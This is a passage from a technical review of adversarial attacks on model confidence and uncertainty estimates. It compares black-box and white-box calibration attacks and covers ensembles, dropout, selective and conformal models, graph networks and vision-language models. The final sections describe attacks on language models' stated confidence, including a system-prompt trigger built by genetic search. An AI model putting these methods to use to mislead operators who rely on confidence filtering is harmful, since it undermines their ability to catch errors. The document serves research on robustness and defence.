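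Even at a bound of 0.05, the transferred attack was still weaker on every network than the white-box attack at 0.005. The attack direction probably became less effective over the longer steps, as in the white-box test on MobileNetV2. On VGG16, a user who accepted more than 60% of predictions would have seen more errors at 0.005 than at 0.05.

The attacks also changed pixels by less than the nominal bounds allowed, and by different amounts. At a bound of 0.05, the transferred attack on ResNet-50 changed pixels by 0.021 on average because larger steps changed too many labels. At 0.005, it changed them by 0.0034, compared with 0.0022 for the white-box attack. The white-box attack did more damage with a smaller change, so comparing the attacks at equal bounds understates its advantage.

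### Transfer without checking the target's label

ACE's label queries keep the target's labels fixed but do little to find a harmful direction. Obadinma and colleagues tested transfer without querying the target's labels. They ran underconfidence attacks on a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 images, then gave the altered images to a ResNet-50 and to an ensemble that averages the two networks' probabilities. The attack only had to preserve the transformer's label.

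They do not report accuracy for these tests, but their other figures limit its possible range. The KS error is the largest gap between two running totals, one ending at the accuracy and the other at the average confidence, so these two cannot differ by more than the KS error. The last column uses this rule.

| Target and attack | ECE | KS | Average confidence | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
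| ResNet-50, no attack | 0.051 | 0.035 | 91.6% | 88.1% (reported) |
| ResNet-50, Square Attack | 0.104 | 0.101 | 78.0% | 67.9–88.1% |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 0.196 | 0.194 | 72.9% | 53.5–92.3% |
| Ensemble, no attack | 0.028 | 0.015 | 92.0% | 90.5–93.5% |
| Ensemble, Square Attack | 0.091 | 0.086 | 70.8% | 62.2–79.4% |
| Ensemble, PGD | 0.048 | 0.014 | 63.7% | 62.3–65.1% |

The PGD attack lowered the ensemble's accuracy by at least 25 points, so it changed some of the predicted labels. The ensemble's ECE of 0.048 is low only because its confidence and accuracy fell together. The Square Attack lowered the ensemble's accuracy by at least 11 points.

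The ensemble's rows suggest that the attack probably changed some of ResNet-50's predicted labels, although ResNet-50's own rows are compatible with unchanged labels. When both networks give the correct class the highest probability, their average does too, so the ensemble can be wrong only on images where at least one network is wrong. The transformer was wrong on 6.5% of images, and the attack should not have changed this. If both PGD tests used the same altered images, ResNet-50 must have been wrong on at least 28.4% of them, so its accuracy was at most 71.6%.

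That is below its average confidence of 72.9%, so an attack meant to cause underconfidence seems to have left ResNet-50 overconfident. Its accuracy may have been much lower than 71.6%. ECE and the KS error are almost equal, which usually means a model is miscalibrated in the same direction at nearly every confidence level. If ResNet-50 was consistently overconfident, its accuracy would be near 54%.

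Obadinma and colleagues conclude that their attacks transfer to other models, though less effectively than attacks made directly on the target, and that an ensemble does not fully protect against them. The altered images clearly harmed other models, but most of the harm from PGD appears to have been lost accuracy, which an operator who monitors accuracy could notice. The attacker could have prevented the accuracy loss by querying the target for its label and shrinking the perturbation whenever the label changed.

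### Why PGD lost to random squares

ACE's white-box version was stronger than its transferred version in every comparison, but in the experiments of Obadinma and colleagues, the black-box attack was usually stronger than the white-box attack. Their black-box attacker could read the target's scores, and their white-box attack was the modified PGD with ten steps and heavy dropout. The table shows ECE after the maximum miscalibration attack, with ε = 0.05 for both the black-box and white-box versions.

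| Network and dataset | Before attack | Black-box (Square Attack) | White-box (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.187 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.035 | 0.397 | 0.375 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.019 | 0.419 | 0.226 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.064 | 0.616 | 0.260 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 0.137 | 0.415 | 0.488 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | 0.040 | 0.519 | 0.302 |

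The white-box attack did less damage than the black-box attack in five of the six cases. The two Caltech-101 results are close to ties, because the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. With the plain underconfidence attack, PGD did more damage on both Caltech-101 networks (0.388 versus 0.361, and 0.489 versus 0.426). On CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, the black-box attack did much more damage.

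The black-box attack was also stronger on the other CIFAR-100 models that Obadinma and colleagues attacked both ways, including three sizes of Swin Transformer, an extension of the vision transformer. Across eight models, ECE ranged from 0.461 to 0.616 after the black-box attack and from 0.117 to 0.279 after the white-box attack. The pattern is therefore not limited to one network, but the additional models do not make the comparison any fairer, because all the white-box attacks used the same method.

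A white-box attacker can also run the Square Attack, so the best white-box attack is always at least as strong as the best black-box one. The particular version of PGD that lost had settings that put it at a disadvantage, so these results don't show that gradients are useless.

The dropout mask probably weakened the attack most. For underconfidence, it discarded 95% of the pixel changes at each step. If each step drew a new mask, about 60% of the colour values would never have changed in ten steps. Even if the attack had accepted every step, the values would have moved by at most 0.0098 on average, a fifth of the bound. By contrast, each successful square moves every pixel inside it by the full 0.05.

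PGD's fixed step size also prevented finer adjustments near the decision boundary. Obadinma and colleagues also blame the changes they made to keep the labels fixed, and note that ordinary PGD is far better than the Square Attack at reducing accuracy.

PGD also took only ten steps, while the Square Attack used up to 1,000 queries. Each PGD step needs a backward pass as well as a forward one, but PGD's total budget was still far smaller. This difference seems to matter less than the mask and the step size. PGD came closest to winning on Caltech-101, where the Square Attack used the most queries and PGD should have lost most heavily if budget were the main problem. The Square Attack's slow progress there suggests that the Caltech-101 networks respond less to each change, in which case PGD's fixed steps would also have flipped fewer labels.

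ACE gives further reason to think that the method was at fault. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that the maximum miscalibration attack uses the same rule as ACE to decide whose confidence to raise and whose to lower. ACE almost completely reversed the confidence ranking of ImageNet networks with one gradient per image and a tenth of PGD's bound. The datasets and metrics differ, so these results do not show how ACE would have compared with random squares.

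Random search can sometimes beat a strong gradient attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the Square Attack, which uses random search, outperformed white-box attacks on some models trained to resist label changes. On others it roughly matched PGD, even when PGD had up to 10,000 restarts. Some of those models had gradient masking, meaning that their gradients were tiny or misleading although harmful inputs existed nearby. Masking does not affect the Square Attack because it does not use gradients. The networks in the table above had no such defensive training. Softmax saturation can weaken gradients on very confident images, but ACE worked well on ordinary softmax networks.

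### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would run the black-box and white-box attacks on the same images and networks, with the same loss and perturbation bound. The white-box attack should be able to shorten its steps after a label change, and the researchers should tune both attacks with equal care. Because a gradient step takes more computation than a query, they should plot damage against both computing time and the number of queries. They should also report accuracy on the altered images, the average perturbation size, and AURC alongside ECE.

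Testing ACE with score access would help separate the value of gradients from the value of seeing the confidence. After each step computed on the substitute, the attacker would query the target's scores and keep the step only if the loss had fallen and the label had not changed. If this attack were nearly as strong as the white-box attack, an attacker with a good substitute would gain little from the target's gradients.

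No comparison of this kind seems to have appeared for calibration attacks by October 2026. A useful first step would be to use the code released by Obadinma and colleagues to repeat their PGD experiments with backtracking instead of the dropout mask.

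## Attacks on ensembles, dropout and models that can abstain

Most of the attacks so far changed the softmax confidence of a single network. Some systems estimate uncertainty in other ways, for example by comparing the answers of several networks. These estimators could in principle resist calibration attacks better, because an attacker might find it harder to change the confidence of several networks at once.

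### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their softmax outputs. Its uncertainty is high when the average confidence is low or the members disagree.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout continues to switch off random units after training, runs the same image through the network many times, and treats the runs like the members of an ensemble. Engineers can also add dropout to a network trained without it.

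Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) needs only one run of the network. It learns a central point, or centroid, for each class in the network's feature space. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty.

SelectiveNet has a separate output, the selector, whose score is used to decide whether to accept each prediction. Training minimises the error rate among accepted predictions at a coverage (the share of predictions accepted) chosen in advance, such as 70%.

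### Lowering uncertainty on every input

Ledda and colleagues define an attack on any uncertainty estimate $U$ as a search for the perturbation $\delta$, within the bound, that minimizes or maximizes $U(x + \delta)$. They implemented only the version that minimizes it. The attack does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, and it does not require the predicted label to stay the same, so it is a calibration attack only on inputs whose label does not change.

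They tested three objectives on ensembles and MC dropout. Let $p_s$ be the vector of class probabilities from run s of S, and $\bar p$ the average over all runs, both computed on the altered image. The minimum variance attack makes the runs agree by minimising

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\|p_s\|^2 - \|\bar p\|^2$$

The auto-target attack, which Carlini and Wagner had used in 2017 to get past a detector of adversarial examples, minimises

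$$-\log \bar p_c$$

where c is the most likely wrong class. The stabilising attack minimises the same expression, but c is simply the most likely class, right or wrong.

The minimum variance attack can succeed without making the model look confident. Suppose three runs on a two-class problem give the top class 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If the attacker moves all three to 0.6, the variance falls to zero, but the average confidence drops from 0.7 to 0.6. The entropy of the average prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, rises from 0.61 to 0.67. The stabilising attack lowers both variance and entropy, because an average close to 1 requires every run to be close to 1. At an average confidence of 0.99, the variance cannot exceed 0.02.

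The auto-target attack has to change a correct label before it can lower the uncertainty. As the image approaches the decision boundary, the runs' predictions differ more, and they agree again only once the image is well inside the wrong class. Attackers usually save the first misclassified image, but its uncertainty is still high, so Ledda and colleagues got better results by saving the image with the lowest uncertainty at any step.

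### What the attacks did to each estimator

Ledda and colleagues used 150 steps of PGD, at bounds from 1/255 to 8/255, to attack ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The stabilising attack beat the other two on MC dropout, whether the network had been trained with dropout or had it added later. Networks with dropout added later started with a higher variance, which was harder to reduce to zero. Accuracy did not fall under the minimum variance or stabilising attacks, although individual labels may still have changed.

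At 8/255, the variance fell to about $10^{-6}$ for ensembles of five networks and about $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout, from similar starting levels. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested. But the standard deviations are 0.001 and 0.01, so in both cases a user would see predictions differ by only about a percentage point or less. Ensembles probably reached the lower variance because their members are fixed, so the attacker can optimise against the exact networks the operator will use, whereas dropout draws new random runs each time.

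A second experiment by Ledda and colleagues shows the practical damage more clearly. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. A good uncertainty estimator should reject the unfamiliar images first, and all the estimators did this reasonably well before the attack. As the perturbations to the unfamiliar images grew, the estimators began to reject the familiar images first. For networks trained with dropout, the minimum variance attack was less effective than the stabilising attack.

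DUQ also failed quickly under small perturbations. It is easy to attack because a single distance determines both the label and the uncertainty, so an attacker who moves an image close to any centroid gets a confident prediction. (The published attack formula minimises a kernel that is largest at the centroid, so it works only if the kernel is read as a distance.) At larger bounds, accuracy on the mixed images did not drop to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that DUQ may place unfamiliar images too far from any centroid for the attack to bring them close. A simpler explanation is that the attack took ten steps of 0.001, which can move a pixel by at most 0.01 (about 2.6/255), so raising the bound beyond that could not have made it stronger.

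### Image segmentation

A segmentation model gives a class and an uncertainty for every pixel. The uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes abruptly. Ledda and colleagues found that the minimum variance attack lowered the overall variance but was less effective at these edges.

They therefore designed an attack that removes the edges. It chooses the class c that covers most of the image, usually the background, and minimises

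$$-\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \log f(x + \delta)_{\omega,c}$$

where Ω is the set of pixels and $f(\cdot)_{\omega,c}$ is the probability of class c at pixel ω. In two examples from PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, this lowered both variance and entropy across the image at a bound of 2/255. Pushing the whole image towards a wrong class instead did not lower uncertainty as much.

This attack breaks the label constraint by design. If it succeeded completely on a scan with a tumour, the model would confidently mark the whole scan as background. A version that preserved labels would have to raise the model's confidence in the class it currently predicts for each pixel, including at the edges between classes, where this is hardest.

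### Larger ensembles resist small perturbations

Galil and El-Yaniv used their ACE algorithm, which checks that each label is unchanged, on ensembles of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives AURC under white-box attack.

| Networks in the ensemble | No attack | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.177 | 0.533 |
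| 5 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.511 |

At 0.0005, the single network ranked its predictions worse than random, while all three ensembles still ranked theirs better than random. At 0.005, the ensembles had lost nearly all of this advantage. The ensemble of ten had an AURC of 0.511, about 92% of the worst possible value for its accuracy.

The linear model used earlier helps explain both results. In that model, the ensemble's average margin depends on the average of its members' weights. Weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so a perturbation of a given size moves the average margin less than it would move a typical member's margin. If the members' weights were unrelated, the effect of the best perturbation would shrink roughly with the square root of the number of members. The increases in AURC at 0.0005 (0.199, 0.112, 0.091 and 0.071) are close to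 this pattern. An attacker could offset this protection with a larger bound, and even with unrelated weights, ten times the bound would be enough to offset an ensemble of 100.

However, the members of an ensemble share some weaknesses, and adding more members cannot remove these. The black-box attacks described earlier, which used perturbations crafted on other networks, raised the AURC of an ensemble of five from 0.064 to as much as 0.279. If the members were completely unrelated, such perturbations would have no effect on the ensemble on average.

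These results don't directly contradict Ledda and colleagues' finding that ensembles were the least robust, because the two studies tested different things. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, while Ledda and colleagues compared them with MC dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well the models ranked right predictions above wrong ones, and Ledda and colleagues measured how low the attack pushed uncertainty. The attacks also differed, since Galil and El-Yaniv used one gradient per image and Ledda and colleagues used 150 steps at bounds up to six times larger. Neither study compared ensembles and dropout on the same network with the same ranking metric.

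### Attacking softmax instead of the estimator

Galil and El-Yaniv compared two white-box attacks on MC dropout. The direct attack followed the gradient of the uncertainty score, computed over the dropout runs. The indirect attack switched dropout off and followed the gradient of the softmax confidence. In both cases, they measured the damage to the dropout score. Each cell below gives the AURC for the direct attack, then the indirect one. Without an attack, AURC was between 0.086 and 0.120.

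| Network and uncertainty score | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, entropy over 30 runs | 0.111 / 0.109 | 0.323 / 0.343 | 0.588 / 0.623 |
| VGG16, entropy over 30 runs | 0.102 / 0.101 | 0.313 / 0.334 | 0.434 / 0.503 |
| MobileNetV2, variance over 10 runs | – | 0.322 / 0.371 | 0.453 / 0.624 |
| VGG16, variance over 10 runs | – | 0.297 / 0.362 | 0.415 / 0.566 |

The direct attack was slightly more effective at the smallest bound, but the indirect attack did more damage at the larger ones. The one exception was VGG16 at 0.005 with entropy over 10 runs, where the direct attack gave an AURC of 0.521 and the indirect attack 0.408. Even there, the Brier score was worse under the indirect attack.

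Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that softmax gives the attacker a more direct way to control the margin. A short calculation shows why this could matter for variance. With two classes, suppose the margin varies between runs with variance v. The variance of the confidence p is then approximately

$$\big(p(1-p)\big)^2\, v$$

The factor in front of v is about 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.0625 when p is 0.5. An attacker who lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.5 therefore multiplies the variance by more than 600, even if the runs' margins differ no more than before. The direct attack instead starts where the variance is almost flat and follows a gradient that depends partly on which units were randomly turned off.

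The difference between small and large bounds fits this explanation. The gradient of the score gives the best direction for a very small step, but ACE keeps the same direction for the whole step, and the softmax direction seems to stay useful over a larger step. An attack that recalculated the gradient of the score along the way might close the gap. A defender who tests MC dropout against only the direct attack would overestimate its robustness.

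Without access to gradients, the attacker did slightly less damage to MC dropout than to ordinary softmax. At 0.005, AURC on MobileNetV2 rose from 0.095 to 0.213 with 30 dropout runs, and from 0.090 to 0.237 with softmax. Using 10 runs instead of 30 made almost no difference. The label constraint is less exact with dropout because the same image can get a different label from one run to the next. Accuracy in these experiments varied by less than 0.2 percentage points.

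### SelectiveNet accepts its errors

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, either through the selector or through the softmax confidence. In both cases, they used the selector's score to decide which predictions to accept. The table shows the error rate among accepted predictions at a bound of 0.005. The last column, calculated from the overall error rate and the coverage, shows what the rate would be if the model accepted every error.

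| Main network | Coverage | No attack | Attack on selector | Attack on softmax | Every error accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% | 7.98% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% | 8.30% |

The softmax attack caused almost every error to be accepted. With VGG16, abstaining raised the error rate above the 6.46% that a user would have had by accepting every prediction. SelectiveNet's selector shares most of its network with the classifier, which probably explains why a perturbation aimed at softmax also changed the selector's score. At 0.0005, the two attacks did about equal damage.

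These figures assume that the operator accepts a fixed share of inputs. If the operator instead used a fixed threshold on the selector's score, the attack would also change how many inputs the model accepts. If the attack pushed many correct predictions below the threshold, the operator would see more abstentions and might notice the attack.

### Bayesian, evidential and conformal methods

More recent studies have attacked other kinds of uncertainty estimate, but generally without requiring the predicted label to stay the same. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) attacked Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over a distribution of possible weights. (Ensembles and MC dropout are often used to approximate this.) The attacks raised the entropy of the network's predictions on the handwritten MNIST digits it had learned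 to classify, and lowered it on images of letters, which were unfamiliar to it. With an l2 bound of 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.018, entropy became nearly useless for telling digits from letters.

Arce and colleagues found that entropy was easier to raise than to lower, as expected from the softmax results for single networks. However, they raised it on images of digits and lowered it on images of letters, so the difference may partly come from the images. They also used a very small network, with two hidden layers of ten units.

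Their regression experiments come closer to a label constraint. In one test, the attacker tried to make the prediction four times as variable without changing its average. The attack failed on a linear model fitted to 1,000 examples with two unrelated input variables, because most of the remaining uncertainty was random noise that no change to the input could affect. When the two variables were almost perfectly correlated, the attack increased the variance but also shifted the average.

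Evidential models output the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) explains that the distribution's mean, $\alpha_k/S$, gives the class probabilities, while the total $S$ measures how much evidence the model has. An attacker can therefore target the evidence as well as the probabilities. Changing the parameters from (90, 5, 5) to (18, 1, 1) keeps the label and all three probabilities the same but cuts the evidence from 100 to 20. An operator would see this large rise in uncertainty only by checking $S$. Sournac and colleagues designed an attack that distorts the parameters as much as possible, but they use it to train models and do not require the label to stay fixed. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that evidence-based uncertainty can stay low under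 FGSM unless training penalises evidence for wrong classes. FGSM tries to change the label, so this result doesn't show how well the penalty would work against an attack on the uncertainty itself.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The operator sets the threshold for including a label on a separate group of calibration examples. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, attack the size of the set by maximising

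$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_k(\tilde{x}) - r_y(\tilde{x})}{T}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, $r_y$ is the logit of the true class and T is a smoothing constant. This is a soft count of the classes that score at least as high as the true one. On a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the average set grew from 1.5 to 4.0 labels on CIFAR-10 and from 8.8 to 32.3 on CIFAR-100.

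Ordinary PGD produced sets almost as large, at 4.0 and 32.1 labels, so much of the growth may have come from lost accuracy. The attack's objective is highest when every other class ranks above the true one, which would make any correct prediction wrong. Bao and colleagues also attacked the calibration examples, which kept coverage near 90%. An operator who had set the threshold on clean images could not rely on that coverage. As *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out, an attacker could then either make the sets miss the true label or keep it in sets too large to be useful.

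The second kind of attack can preserve the predicted label. Suppose a conformal method's prediction set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the set contains only that label. If an attacker changes the top four probabilities to 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, the correct class still has the highest probability and is still in the set, but the set now contains four labels.

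## Attacks on graph, language and vision-language models

An attacker can shrink the perturbation to an image until the model's label stays the same, but can't do this with a graph or text because adding or removing an edge or replacing a word is a discrete change. Language models also write answers instead of picking one of K classes, and their operators may read confidence from token probabilities, the network's internal states, or a percentage stated in the reply.

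### Editing a graph one edge at a time

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes of a network, such as the accounts in a payment system, from their own features and those of their neighbours. Dang and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who lowers the model's fraud score from 99% to 60% by adding transactions with both honest and fraudulent accounts. The model still labels the account as fraudulent, but an automated system may no longer act on that label. Their attacker has full access to the model but can only add or remove edges that touch the target node.

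A single edit can have a large effect. If a model roughly averages a node's features with those of its three neighbours, a fourth neighbour makes up a fifth of the new average. Dang and colleagues first combined the margin loss with an existing method, the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA). Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 if they are not. FGA estimates the effect of an edit as

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij}$$

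where $\Delta A_{ij}$ is 1 for a new edge and −1 for a removed one. It then makes the edit with the largest estimated benefit. Many attacks ended without any edit, mostly on predictions with a confidence near 0.55, because the first edit would have changed the label.

Their Unified Graph Calibration Attack (UGCA) adds four components to this method. To lower confidence, it works as follows:

1. Keep a queue of candidate graphs, starting with the original. In each round, take the five in which the target node's original class has the lowest probability.
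2. Choose a loss for each candidate. If the node still has its label, use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output and the uniform distribution. If the label has changed, use $-\log p$ for the original class, so that the next edit tries to restore it. This switch is the hybrid loss.
3. Estimate how much each possible edit would improve the loss, and multiply that by the estimated margin after the edit. This is the reranking step.
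4. Make each of the five best edits on a separate copy of the graph, and add the copies to the queue. Keeping several candidates in this way is called beam search.
5. Stop when the edit budget runs out, and return the graph at the top of the queue.

The KL loss, $\sum_k p_k \log(K p_k)$, avoids the two-way ties that can stop a margin attack early. It also has a smaller gradient for closing the gap between the top two classes when they are already close. If their probabilities are 0.40 and 0.38, the loss weights changes in them almost equally. But however small the gradient, each edit adds or removes a whole edge, so the loss alone cannot prevent a label change.

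For the top class m and the runner-up n, the reranking factor is

$$R = p_m - p_n + \frac{\partial (p_m - p_n)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij}$$

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls in proportion to the margin. An edit that lowers the margin by 0.6 would flip the label, so it gets a negative score. An edit that lowers it by 0.45 scores 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.02, and one that lowers it by 0.25 scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06. Reranking therefore puts edits that remove about half of the remaining margin first, which leaves room for errors in the estimate.

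However, the published pseudocode mistakenly compares the current prediction with the node's true label instead of the model's original prediction. If the model had misclassified the node, the hybrid loss would push the prediction toward the true label, which breaks the label constraint. As written, UGCA is a calibration attack in the strict sense only on correctly classified nodes.

In a test on 100 nodes, UGCA succeeded on all of them and lowered confidence by 0.36 on average. FGA succeeded on 76 and lowered confidence by 0.29 on average. Random edits around the target node lowered confidence by 0.24, about two thirds of UGCA's reduction, so an attacker can achieve much of the effect without optimisation.

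The main experiments used at most five edits to attack a standard GNN after recalibration. The table gives ECE for temperature scaling and for DCGC, a recalibration method that changes edge weights. Dang and colleagues report ECE without an attack for only four of the datasets. The class counts are for the standard versions of the datasets.

| Dataset (classes) | Temperature scaling, no attack | Margin loss with FGA | UGCA | DCGC, no attack | UGCA |
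|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (3) | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.135 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| Citeseer (6) | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| Cora (7) | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
| CoraML (7) | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Physics (5) | – | 0.068 | 0.113 | – | 0.011 |
| Photo (8) | – | 0.025 | 0.030 | – | 0.010 |
| OGBN-Arxiv (40) | – | 0.010 | 0.016 | – | 0.011 |
| Reddit (41) | – | 0.004 | 0.006 | – | 0.002 |

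Beam search contributed the most on PubMed, where ECE with temperature scaling was about 0.074 without it. On Cora, the KL loss raised ECE from 0.048 to 0.073, and reranking raised it to 0.079. The hybrid loss then lowered it to 0.071, and beam search raised it to 0.089. When Dang and colleagues varied the budget on Cora and CoraML from half to twice the average number of neighbours, ECE rose substantially with temperature scaling but levelled off with DCGC.

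These ECE values are oddly small. If a calibrated model's predicted labels stay the same and its average confidence falls by 0.36, ordinary ECE must rise to about 0.36, but the highest value for any of the nine recalibration methods is 0.16. Dang and colleagues may have used class-wise ECE, which appears in their proofs. It measures the calibration error of each class separately and averages over the K classes. When the top class loses 0.36, the other classes gain 0.36 between them, so class-wise ECE can rise by about 0.72/K. That gives 0.10 for Cora (seven classes) and 0.018 for OGBN-Arxiv (40 classes), both close to the measured values, but 0.24 for PubMed (three classes), well above the measured 0.135.

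### Are accurate models with many classes more vulnerable?

Dang and colleagues claim that vulnerability grows with both accuracy and the number of classes. They base this on two formulas for an ideal attack on a model with accuracy q:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{over}} = \frac{(K-2)q + 1}{K}, \qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{under}} = q - \frac{1}{K}$$

The underconfidence formula matches the ceiling for ordinary ECE derived earlier, and it does rise with both accuracy and K. The overconfidence formula is wrong. If every prediction is correct, a confidence of 1 is perfectly calibrated and ECE is 0, but the formula gives (K − 1)/K.

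Among nodes to which the model gives zero probability for class k, the proof mistakenly counts correct predictions of other classes when it should count the nodes that belong to class k. With the right count, class-wise ECE is 2(1 − q)/K, where q is accuracy and K is the number of classes, so it falls as either rises. Ordinary ECE is 1 − q. At 90% accuracy with seven classes, the published formula gives a class-wise ECE of 0.79 and the corrected one gives 0.03, while ordinary ECE is 0.10. In the experiments, overconfidence attacks on four datasets produced values from 0.018 to 0.088, and ECE fell for some combinations of dataset and recalibration method.

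A more accurate model is therefore more exposed to underconfidence attacks and less exposed to overconfidence attacks. At 90% accuracy, the highest ECE an underconfidence attack can cause rises from 0.57 with three classes to 0.88 with 40. But in the measured results, PubMed has the fewest classes and the highest ECE. Dividing by K could produce that pattern by itself. The graphs also differ in density. Reddit's nodes have hundreds of neighbours on average, so five edits change little. A better test would merge classes within one graph and report ordinary ECE.

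### Changing confidence while a written answer stays the same

The attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, introduced earlier, slightly alters an image without changing a vision-language model's written answer about it. With a perturbation bound of 8/255, the attack lowered the model's confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones.

The attacks targeted four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three question-answering benchmarks. Each of the 12 model-benchmark pairs had 1,000 items, half of which the model answered correctly. The seven confidence scores included the probability of the answer's tokens, the outputs of small classifiers (probes) trained on the model's internal states, and a measure of how stable the answer is when those states change slightly. Two more scores combined several signals or took the answer into account.

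Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the damage with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking gives 0.5. Before the attack, the median over the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 for each combination of model and benchmark. After the attack, it was 0.09 or lower for every combination, and 83 of the 84 individual results were below 0.5.

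This attacker knows which answers are correct. An attacker without that knowledge can treat answers that start with high confidence as correct and the rest as wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on two of the seven scores, and AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is still worse than random but far from a full reversal of the ranking.

To explain the one result above 0.5, they split the pairs of correct and wrong answers into those with identical wording and those with different wording. If a share w of pairs has identical wording, then

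$$\mathrm{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

where each A is the AUROC within that group. The exception was the answer-aware score for the Molmo2-4B model on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in an image. There, w was 0.525, $A_{\text{same}}$ was 0.567 and $A_{\text{different}}$ was 0.467, which gives 0.520. The attack could not move these scores far enough to reverse most pairs with the same answer. The result is not clearly above chance, though, because its uncertainty interval includes 0.5.

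An attacker who keeps the answer fixed can still change the probabilities of tokens that the model does not choose. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack while limiting the KL divergence of the whole next-token distribution to 0.2 at every position. For one probe, 62% of the damage remained on average, and 36% remained at a limit of 0.05. Confidence read from internal states can change a great deal even when the model's outputs hardly change, although the stricter limit prevented much of the damage.

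They also simulated a system that accepts only confident answers. Its threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. After the attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers that it had previously rejected. For the InternVL3.5-2B model on POPE, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. In all 12 combinations, when the attack targeted the system's own confidence score, filtering by confidence gave lower accuracy than accepting every answer, even after they adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong.

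Longer answers gave less consistent results. With answers of about 90 tokens, only around 3% of attack steps preserved the text. The attack still reversed the ranking by token probability on all four models. It pushed two of the probes below chance on Gemma-3-12B and Molmo2-4B, but on the other two models those probes' AUROC stayed between 0.58 and 0.62. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain the difference by the models' size, design or sensitivity to small image changes.

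Training the probes to resist the attack made them less informative on clean images. On Gemma-3-12B with POPE, the lightest training gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on clean images. This training changed only the probes, so these results don't rule out a better outcome from training the whole model.

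Asking a separate model to judge the answer helped only while the attacker had little access to that model. The averages below cover 12 pairs of answering and judging models.

| Attacker's access to the judging model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, attack built on the answering model | 0.571 |
| Its accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Its scores | 0.480 |
| Its gradients | 0.287 |

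The small drop in the second row points to the attack's main limit. The attacker needs the gradients of the model that supplies the confidence and has to build a new perturbation for each image, because perturbations transferred poorly between models and no single one worked across images. The threat is most realistic when the model's weights are published and the attacker controls the image file. Even then, JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. Some perturbations were also visible on close inspection.

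### Attacks on confidence stated in words

Users of commercial language models often cannot see token probabilities, but they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, as in "B, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for prompts that lower this number. When they attacked questions, the altered text had to stay close in meaning to the original, but the model's answer could change.

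One method deletes each word in turn to see how much the stated confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms. Another makes random edits, such as swapping or deleting words, to search for a version with lower confidence. A third adds a "trigger" to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The trigger is a string of words that can lower confidence on many questions. A genetic algorithm builds it by testing random strings of uncertainty-related words, recombining the best ones and replacing some of their words. A variant uses GPT-4 to produce more natural text.

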